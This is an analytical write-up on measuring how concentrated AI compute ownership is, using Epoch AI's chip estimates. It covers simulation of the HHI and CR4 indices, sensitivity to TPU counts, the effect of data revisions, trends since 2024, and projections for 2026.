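    nvidia = draw Nvidia chips sold outside China
    group  = draw the four cloud companies' combined share of nvidia
    w      = draw a weight for each of the four
    for each cloud company i:
        x[i] = nvidia * group * w[i] / sum(w)
    x[Meta] = nvidia * (draw Meta's share)
    x[CoreWeave], x[xAI] = draw from data-centre estimates
    unlisted = nvidia - sum(x)
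    if unlisted < 0: start this draw again

    add TPUs to x[Google] and Amazon's own chips to x[Amazon]
    split AMD's chips among Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and unlisted
    china = draw Chinese companies' chips

    total = sum(x) + unlisted + china
    s     = 100 * x / total, sorted from largest to smallest
    HHI   = sum of s^2
    CR4   = s[1] + s[2] + s[3] + s[4]

report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of HHI and of CR4
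```

The weights `w` set how the four cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle) split the group's chips, and `group` sets the group's total. Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies provided about 50% of its data-centre revenue limit `group` to a narrow range. Epoch AI's method requires the central estimates for individual companies to fit these disclosures, and scaling the weights applies the same requirement to every draw. A full version would apply it quarter by quarter, because the disclosed percentage and the set of companies it covers both changed.

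Without the condition, separate intervals for each customer can add up to very different totals. An earlier and simpler Epoch AI model, which covered sales up to mid-2024, estimated separate ranges for four large customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue. The low ends add up to about 31% and the high ends to 64%.

Scaling also creates negative correlations between the companies' chip counts. When Amazon's weight is low in a draw, the other three companies get more chips. Epoch AI notes that the uncertainty here may be evidential rather than causal. If Amazon's share is smaller than analysts think, some other company's share must be larger for the group to match Nvidia's figure, but that company need not have bought more because Amazon bought less.

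For numbers of chips and prices, a log-normal distribution is a sensible choice, because these cannot be negative and an estimate is about as likely to be 20% too low as 20% too high. Given a 90% interval from L to U,

median = √(L × U)

standard deviation of the logarithm = (ln U − ln L) / 3.29

For the TPU interval, these come to 3.74 million H100e and 0.118. The exact shape of the distribution makes little difference. When Epoch AI switched its price models for AMD chips and TPUs to log-normal distributions in January 2026, its medians and intervals barely changed.

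Epoch AI explains that some rows have no published interval because it has no probabilistic model for those figures, not because it is certain of them. For xAI, the analyst can use Epoch AI's separate model of computing use, which gives a one-in-three chance that part of the next section of Colossus 2 was running by the end of 2025. At that model's 95th percentile, the Colossus sites had 714,000 H100e instead of about 554,000. Giving xAI the higher number and taking the extra chips from the unlisted row raises the HHI by only 5 points.

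With 10,000 draws, the randomness of the simulation should move the ends of the HHI's range by only a point or two. The quality of the inputs matters far more. Epoch AI publishes both its ownership table and its simulation code. The code is the better starting point because the table lists the estimates separately, and an analyst cannot recover the correlations between them from it.

### Which errors matter most

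The previous section's rule for missing chips also shows which inputs deserve the most attention before anyone runs a simulation. To derive it, let T be the total stock, xⱼ the chips of holder j, sⱼ = xⱼ / T its share as a fraction, and H the index on the 0-to-1 scale. Then

H = (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / T²

Giving holder j a little more computing power has two effects. The sum of squares grows, which raises H by 2xⱼ / T² for each added unit. The total also grows, which lowers H by 2H / T. Together,

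change in H per unit added = 2xⱼ / T² − 2H / T = (2 / T)(sⱼ − H)

Multiplying by 10,000 converts this to HHI points.

H is also the average, across all units of computing power, of the share of the stock that each unit's owner holds. In the base table this average is 12.6%, so extra chips raise the index only if their owner's share is above 12.6%. Amazon's share is 12.5%, so adding chips to its row barely changes the index.

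The formula assumes that the extra chips are new to the total, as they are when the error is in the number of TPUs or Trainium chips. If the total is right but the analyst has assigned chips to the wrong company, moving them from holder k to holder j changes H by

(2 / T)(sⱼ − sₖ) per unit moved

When the chips come from many tiny unlisted holders, sₖ is close to zero. The table gives the exact change in the HHI when one holding is 10% larger than estimated.

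| Holding that is 10% larger | Change if the total grows (points) | Change if the chips come from unlisted holders (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | +64 | +131 |
| Microsoft | +17 | +61 |
| Amazon | +1 | +33 |
| Meta | −1 | +28 |
| Oracle | −7 | +6 |
| CoreWeave | −7 | +4 |
| xAI | −5 | +2 |

Among the named companies, Google and Microsoft matter most in both columns. For Amazon, the effect of an error depends on its source. Even a large mistake in the count of Amazon's own chips hardly changes the HHI. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips by about 1.1 million, and restoring them all would raise the baseline by only 10 points. A mistake in Amazon's share of Nvidia's sales has a larger effect because it leaves the total unchanged.

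Nvidia's group disclosure is especially useful for limiting the effect of errors about Microsoft's holding. Suppose that holding could be 0.4 million H100e higher or lower, about the gap between the two estimates of Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue (21% and 18%). If the difference comes out of the unlisted row, the HHI ranges from 1,194 to 1,330. If the four cloud companies' combined purchases stay fixed, and Google, Amazon and Oracle make up the difference in proportion to their own purchases, the range is only 1,255 to 1,272, because Google's share shrinks as Microsoft's grows and the two effects nearly cancel out. A simulation that ignores the disclosure would greatly overstate the effect of errors about Microsoft.

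The corresponding formulas for CR4, with C as the combined share of the top four written as a fraction, are

change per unit added to a top-four holder = (1 − C) / T

change per unit added to anyone else = −C / T

In the base table, an extra 100,000 H100e raises CR4 by 0.17 percentage points if it belongs to any of the top four, and lowers it by 0.33 points if it belongs to anyone else. CR4 is therefore about twice as sensitive to chips missing from the other rows as to chips missing from the top four.

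### Google's TPUs

The number of TPUs is the largest source of uncertainty in the HHI. The next table compares the base table's 3.8 million H100e with the ends of Epoch AI's interval, keeping every other holding fixed.

| TPUs (million H100e) | Google's total holding (million H100e) | World total (million H100e) | Google's share | HHI | CR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 4.3 | 19.3 | 22.3% | 1,177 | 64.8% |
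| 3.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 25.0% | 1,258 | 66.0% |
| 4.5 | 5.7 | 20.7 | 27.5% | 1,350 | 67.1% |

Using the two ends of the range is safe here because only one input varies and the HHI rises steadily with it. The sensitivity formula gives a change of 87 points in each direction. The exact changes are −82 and +91, so the formula is accurate enough for errors of this size.

The HHI's range is 173 points wide, about 14% of its central value. CR4 varies by just over two percentage points, because Google is only one of the four companies in the sum and the total compute stock rises and falls with Google's holding. CR4 is therefore the more stable index to quote when the main uncertainty is about the largest holder.

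The TPU interval is wide largely because nobody outside the two companies knows what Google pays Broadcom for each chip. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs between 50 and 65%. For a given production cost and amount of spending, the number of chips is proportional to one minus the margin, so a 50% margin implies 43% more chips than a 65% margin. The top of the whole TPU interval is about 45% above the bottom, which is only slightly more than the difference from the margin alone.

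The uncertainty will probably matter more for 2026. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than half the computing power of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. Some of those chips may belong to owners other than Google, so an analyst will have to simulate how TPUs are divided among owners as well as how many there are.

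### A rough range for the base table

An analyst can vary one input at a time and combine the results instead of running a simulation. In the next table, only the TPU range is a published interval. The others are assumptions that fit the evidence.

For Nvidia's sales, the assumption follows from Epoch AI's price ranges, which mostly extend about 13% either side of the middle. If all the prices were wrong in the same direction, Nvidia's total would also be uncertain by about 13%. If the errors were independent across four equally large groups of chips, the uncertainty would be 6 or 7%. The actual uncertainty is probably between these figures, because many of the prices come from the same few analysts.

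| Uncertain input | Assumed 90% range | HHI | CR4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | 3.1–4.5 million H100e | 1,177–1,350 | 64.8–67.1% |
| Four cloud companies' combined share of Nvidia's chips | ±2 percentage points | 1,219–1,299 | 64.9–67.1% |
| Google's Nvidia chips, with the four companies' total fixed | ±0.3 million H100e | 1,227–1,296 | 65.7–66.3% |
| Nvidia's sales outside China | ±10% | 1,230–1,293 | 65.7–66.4% |
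| Meta's share of Nvidia's chips | ±2 percentage points | 1,231–1,289 | 64.8–67.3% |
| Microsoft's Nvidia chips, with the four companies' total fixed | ±0.4 million H100e | 1,255–1,272 | 65.4–66.6% |

If the six errors are independent and their effects roughly linear, the half-width of the combined range is the square root of the sum of the squared individual half-widths. This gives a half-width of about 110 points for the HHI, or a range of roughly 1,150 to 1,370, and a range of about 64 to 68% for CR4. Uncertainty about the TPUs accounts for around 60% of the variance in the HHI, so a reliable TPU price would narrow the range more than better evidence about any other input in the table.

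These ranges are approximate, and a simulation with Epoch AI's own distributions should replace them. But even if each of the six inputs were at whichever end of its range raises the index, the HHI would be about 1,500, well below 1,800.

The ranges do not cover mistakes in the models' structure. A revision in January 2026 raised Epoch AI's estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, but the top of the current interval is only about 21% above its median. In April, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100e that it had counted twice. An interval calculated from a model's inputs is therefore best read as the narrowest reasonable range.

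### The slight upward bias of a simulated index

The average HHI over all draws is slightly higher than the HHI of the average shares. Suppose a company's share is equally likely to be 23% or 27%. Its average share is 25%, which squared is 625. But the average of 23² and 27² is 629. In general, for the companies whose shares the analyst squares,

expected HHI = HHI of the expected shares + sum of the variances of the shares

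The share in the example has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so its variance adds 4 points to the index. The bias is always upward because a variance cannot be negative. It is small in the base table, where the variances of all seven shares add up to less than 10 points under the ranges assumed above. But the bias grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a single share with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points would add 100 points.

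CR4 has a similar bias, which comes from ranking the companies again in every draw. The combined share of the four largest holders in a draw is never less than that of the four companies expected to lead, and it is greater whenever another company displaces one of them. Suppose two companies compete for fourth place, each with an expected share of 5% and an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The larger of their two shares averages 6.1%, so the expected CR4 is 1.1 points higher than if the same company were counted in every draw.

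Re-ranking has almost no effect in the base table. Meta, in fourth place, has 11.5% of the stock and Oracle has 5.5%, so Oracle would very rarely overtake it. Amazon and Meta will often swap places, but that does not change the sum of the top four shares. Re-ranking matters more if the analyst counts all Chinese companies as one holder and includes smuggled chips. With a log-normal distribution fitted to the interval for smuggled chips, China would enter the top four in roughly one draw in eight.

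A simulation handles both effects as long as the analyst calculates the indices within each draw. Calculating them once from the average shares would miss the bias and give no range. An analyst who publishes a table of medians next to simulated indices should note that the two may differ by a few points.

### Measurement errors and choices of definition

A simulation is suited to uncertainty that better evidence could settle, such as how many TPUs Google had or how much Microsoft paid for its Nvidia chips. Choices about what to count, such as whether an index should count owners or users, can't be settled this way, and they move the results much further. Measurement error gives an HHI range of roughly 1,150 to 1,370, while the HHI for the same date is 325 when it counts users, 1,614 when it counts chips and 2,042 when it includes only the seven named companies.

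Some problems involve both a choice of what to count and uncertainty about a fact. An analyst can count all chips sold or only those in operation, but the number in operation is itself uncertain (12 to 16 million H100e, by Epoch AI's figures). An index of users should use the number in operation, so its simulation should vary the delay between sale and operation. At the low end of Epoch AI's ranges, only 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's were running, which would lower the estimates for those two companies' AI labs as well as the total. With these lower estimates and a total of 12 million, the HHI of use rises from 325 to about 490. Changing only the total would raise it to 578.

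A separate interval for each definition is the best way to report the results. Averaging the indices for owners and users gives an HHI of about 790, which describes the concentration of neither group. A single interval covering both would hide how well each index is known. It would run from about 300 to over 1,300 mainly because the definitions differ, so better chip data would hardly narrow it.

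However, there is a serious case for combining the definitions into a single weighted range. Someone deciding whether to act on concentration has to weigh the definitions eventually, and may do it less carefully than an analyst would. A list of separate intervals also lets advocates on either side quote the one that suits them. If the weights were published, readers could at least criticise the judgement behind them. There is some precedent in Epoch AI's documentation. Epoch AI doesn't fully settle what counts as DeepMind's computing power, and instead treats its interval for DeepMind as wide enough to cover the ambiguity.

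Weighting works well when the alternatives are competing answers to one factual question. Epoch AI reasonably weights the two readings of OpenAI's power figure, as IT power or facility power, because one of them is correct. A forecaster could likewise assign a 20% probability to the Chinese government directing all Chinese companies' chips, which would give an expected HHI of 0.8 × 1,258 + 0.2 × 1,289, or about 1,264. But the index for owners and the index for users can both be correct, so there is no probability to weight them by. Any weights would reflect how much the analyst cares about each question, and readers may have different priorities.

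An analyst who still wants a weighted range can publish it next to the separate intervals and state the weights. The main result should include its definition, for example, "Owners of the whole AI compute stock in H100e, end of 2025: HHI about 1,260 (roughly 1,150 to 1,370), CR4 66% (64 to 68%)." Large unlisted holders could contribute at most 65 points to the HHI if none is larger than CoreWeave. That figure belongs in a separate note because it is a bound with no probability attached.

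## Can the estimates show whether concentration is rising?

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The first figure is much less reliable than the second, and a correction in April 2026 changed both.

### Why early 2024 is hard to measure

The series starts in 2024 because Epoch AI's data on Google's TPUs begin in 2023, and totals based on less than a year of past sales proved unstable. The early totals also leave out the chips that Amazon, AMD and Huawei produced before January 2024, when Epoch AI's data on those companies begin.

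This could distort the trend in either direction. Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table lists 48,000 H100e of older in-house chips for Amazon in the first quarter of 2024. If Amazon had added as many in every quarter of 2023, the hyperscalers' share in March 2024 would have been about 66% instead of 63%, and the later rise would have been a third smaller. But adding Huawei's missing chips as well, again at the rate of early 2024, would lower the share to between 61% and 62%.

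The estimates of how Nvidia's chips were divided among companies are also less reliable for the early period. Epoch AI extends the analysts' estimates of each company's share back to 2023, with wider uncertainty margins. For Oracle before 2024, it relies largely on an October 2022 announcement that the company would add "tens of thousands" of Nvidia chips.

These errors matter much less for later dates, because the chips sold by March 2024 come to about 2.5 million H100e, an eighth of the stock at the end of 2025.

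### The indices in March 2024

Epoch AI's downloadable ownership table is the best source for earlier indices, but its sales table allows a rough reconstruction. The reconstruction starts with all sales up to March 2024, scales Amazon's Trainium2 chips down to the current estimate, and assigns each hyperscaler its 2024 share of Nvidia's and AMD's chips. It assigns all TPUs to Google and about 95,000 H100e to CoreWeave, interpolated between CoreWeave's chip counts at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024.

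The five hyperscalers then have 58% of the stock, five percentage points less than Epoch AI's figure. The same method also gives a slightly low total for the end of 2025. The middle column of the table therefore scales up all five shares proportionally to total 63%.

| | March 2024, reconstructed | March 2024, scaled to 63% | December 2025, base table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 19.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
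| Microsoft | 16.0% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | 9.8% | 10.6% | 12.5% |
| Meta | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.5% |
| Oracle | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| CR4 | 54% | 59% | 66% |
| HHI | about 830 | about 980 | 1,258 |

Both indices rose in both versions. Google accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase in the HHI because its TPU fleet grew faster than the stock as a whole. Microsoft's share hardly changed.

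The HHI has risen unless the early figures are badly wrong. For example, it would not have risen if Microsoft had held 24% of the stock in March 2024 instead of about 17%, with the extra chips coming from unlisted holders. But Microsoft's holding would then have equaled a third of all the computing power Nvidia had sold outside China, whereas Epoch AI estimates Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales at 21%.

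Epoch AI reports that China's share, by contrast, has fallen over time. The reconstruction puts it at about 10% in March 2024, compared with 5.5% at the end of 2025. Both figures exclude smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling raises the later share to 8.8%, which removes much of the fall.

### Three corrections

Epoch AI's newsletter first reported a different trend, in which the five companies controlled about two-thirds of the world's computing power, up slightly from about 60% at the start of 2024.

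On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips. It had given Oracle its own row without properly subtracting those chips from "Other", which inflated both "Other" and the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5%. The correction made the ownership data consistent with the separate sales data again. An analyst can catch this kind of error by checking that the owners' holdings add up to the number of chips sold.

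The base table shows how much the error affected the indices. Adding a million H100e to the unlisted holders, with every named company's holding unchanged, raises the total to 21 million and lowers the HHI from 1,258 to 1,141 and CR4 from 66% to 63%.

The published share for the end of 2025 was revised up by about four points, more than half the size of the eight-point trend. The trend kept its direction because the error had also affected the early figures. In the reconstruction, Oracle's Nvidia chips make up nearly 4% of the stock in March 2024. Counting them twice would lower the hyperscalers' share from 63% to about 61%, close to the 60% that Epoch AI first published.

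Two earlier revisions concerned the number and mix of chips. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, only two months after saying it was relatively confident that the number was above 2 million. In January, it raised its estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36%, mainly because it now thought Google had moved to newer models sooner, while its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%.

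The next table undoes one revision at a time and leaves the rest of the base table alone.

| Revision undone | World total (million H100e) | HHI | CR4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 1,258 | 66% |
| TPU models, January 2026 | 19.0 | 1,144 | 64% |
| Trainium2 count, March 2026 | 20.7 | 1,268 | 67% |
| Oracle's chips, April 2026 | 21.0 | 1,141 | 63% |

The Trainium2 revision barely moved the HHI, but it mattered for the ranking because the old count put Amazon almost level with Microsoft. The TPU revision affected the HHI over ten times as much. It also made the trend steeper, because the newer TPU models that Epoch AI added to its estimates arrived mostly in late 2024 and 2025.

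### Comparing two dates

Mixing releases can badly distort a trend. An analyst who took 60% for early 2024 from the newsletter and 71% for the end of 2025 from the current data would find a rise of eleven points. With the current starting figure of 63% and the newsletter's later figure of two-thirds, the rise would be less than four points. The date on a page may not match the release its figures come from. Epoch AI's launch announcement is dated 6 April, before the Oracle correction, but the hyperscalers' share in its text is now "over 70%". The analyst should take both figures from a single download and recalculate every earlier quarter after each new release.

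The unit also has to stay the same. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares growth in two measures of the same chips. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An index that switched from one measure to the other halfway through would give recent purchases extra weight and could show a change in concentration caused only by the switch.

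The list of holders needs the same care. Suppose a new release moves a neocloud with 4% of the stock out of "Other" and into its own row. The HHI rises by 16 points on the day of the release, unless the analyst also gives the company a row in the earlier quarters. Similarly, if an analyst counts China as one holder, adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 30 April 2026 only to the later date would make China's share jump.

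Measurement error obscures a change in concentration less than the ranges for single dates suggest. If Epoch AI's price for a chip is 10% too high at both dates, the error partly cancels out in the difference. A simulation should therefore calculate the index for both dates within each draw and report the range of the change.

### Stock and new sales

The AI compute stock is the sum of several years of purchases, so its concentration can keep rising after the concentration of new purchases has levelled off. If the stock grows by a factor g, and a group with share S of the old stock buys a share F of the new chips, then

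new share = S / g + F × (1 − 1/g)

Between March 2024 and December 2025, the stock grew from about 2.5 to 20 million H100e, and the hyperscalers' holdings grew from about 1.5 to 14.2 million, so they received about 72% of the new computing power. Their share of the stock would have risen from 63% to 71% even if they had received exactly 72% of the new computing power in each of those seven quarters. The published trend is therefore not evidence that they were receiving a growing share of new chips.

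By the end of 2025 that share had probably fallen. Nvidia said its other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Epoch AI put the hyperscalers' combined share of Nvidia's sales at 53% for that quarter, down from around 60% in mid-2025. Voronoi's sales totals for the fourth quarter imply, after allowing for the hyperscalers' discount, that the five companies received about 66% of new Nvidia chips and TPUs combined, which is less than their share of the stock. If they received the same share of all new chips, their share of the stock fell by a point from about 72% between September and the end of the year, a change well within the error of the estimates.

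An analyst who wants to know where concentration is heading should therefore also calculate the indices for each year's sales. Quarterly estimates are less reliable because Nvidia's and Broadcom's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters. To convert between them, Epoch AI spreads sales evenly over each financial quarter, which puts some chips in the wrong calendar quarter when sales are growing fast.

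### Retired chips and chips not yet running

The totals still include retired chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years, so few of those in the base table were old enough to have been retired. Even if owners had scrapped every chip they bought in 2022, the stock would be only 1.4% smaller.

This depends on rapid growth. If sales grow by a factor g each year, 1 / gⁿ of all chips ever sold are more than n years old. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, 6% of the total is more than three years old. With 1.5-fold growth, 30% would be. Retirement would then lower the shares of early buyers, and an index based on cumulative sales would increasingly count chips that are no longer in use.

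The delay between sale and use already matters. A holder's share of the running chips is

share of running chips = share of chips sold × (fraction of the holder's chips running / fraction of the world's chips running)

With a one-quarter delay, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold, or 80%, were running at the end of 2025. The delay raises the shares of companies that install quickly or have bought little recently. CoreWeave had about 92% of its chips running, so its share rises from 4.25% to 4.9%. The estimate for xAI is already based mainly on running data centres, so its holding stays the same while the total shrinks, and its share rises from 2.75% to about 3.4%.

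Fast-growing companies that install chips more slowly lose share when only running chips are counted. In Epoch AI's model of computing use, Google had about 3.4 million of its 5 million H100e in operation, which would be 21% of the running stock. With Meta's figure from the same model, and unchanged shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, the HHI falls to about 1,085. Part of that fall is artificial, because the model uses a longer delay for Google than the one-quarter delay used to estimate the total running stock of 16 million H100e. With a one-quarter delay for everyone, Google's share stays at 25%.

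For measuring a trend, counting chips when vendors sell them is safer than counting them once they are running, because installation times can change, as CoreWeave's did during 2025. If the index counted running chips, a company that had only become faster at installing them would appear to have bought more.

### What has changed in 2026

Epoch AI's published ownership trend ends in December 2025, because the figures for the first quarter of 2026 were not final when it did the analysis. Its sales data are more recent. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold.

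Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100e. At the same growth rate, chip designers would have sold another 19 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 39 million by the end of September and 49 million by the end of December. The base table would then cover about half of the September stock and 40% of the December stock.

What happened to the hyperscalers' share depends on how many of the new chips they bought.

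| Hyperscalers' share of chips sold, January–September 2026 | Their share of the stock at the end of September |
|---|---|
| 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 69% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 50% | 61% |

The evidence from Nvidia favours the middle rows. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, reports that Nvidia earned $48.7 billion from hyperscale customers in mid-2026. That is 51% of the $96.2 billion reported in International Business Times' *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom* (2026). The larger figure appears to cover the whole company, so the hyperscalers' share of data-centre revenue would be a little higher. That share is probably close to its January 2026 level and below its mid-2025 level, if Nvidia still defines hyperscalers the same way.

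Chen also finds that Nvidia received 26.8% of what the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment, down from a peak of 33.2% three quarters earlier. This drop does not show that the operators' share of the world's chips fell. Their total spending rose by 87% in a year, and the money that did not go to Nvidia paid for their own chips as well as buildings and power equipment.

Google's own chips are the main reason to expect the hyperscalers to keep most of their share. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the mix also shifted to more powerful models. If first-quarter shipments matched the second quarter's 1 million H100e, Broadcom delivered more TPU computing power in nine months than Google had accumulated by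 the end of 2025.

If Google owned all of these TPUs and kept buying about 8% of Nvidia's chips, it would still have about a quarter of the stock. But some TPUs now belong to the fleet that investors are financing for Anthropic, and every 500,000 H100e in that fleet lowers Google's share by 1.3 points. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive as saying that shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are growing too. Epoch AI's totals have not included these custom chips, so the part of the stock they miss may be growing.

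The shares for the end of 2025 are therefore still a reasonable guide to who the largest owners are, but a less reliable guide to the exact level of concentration. If the five hyperscalers' combined share has fallen to between 66 and 69%, and their proportions relative to one another are unchanged, the HHI is now about 1,070 to 1,170. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, could change those proportions. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026, so the companies that receive the first large deliveries could gain share quickly.

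Concentration among users may be rising at the same time. If we assume a one-quarter delay for the world's chips at both dates, Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's share of the running stock rose from about 8% at the end of 2024 to 11% a year later. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. An equal split of that 80% between the two would put the HHI of use at 3,200 or more, even if ownership of the chips had become less concentrated.
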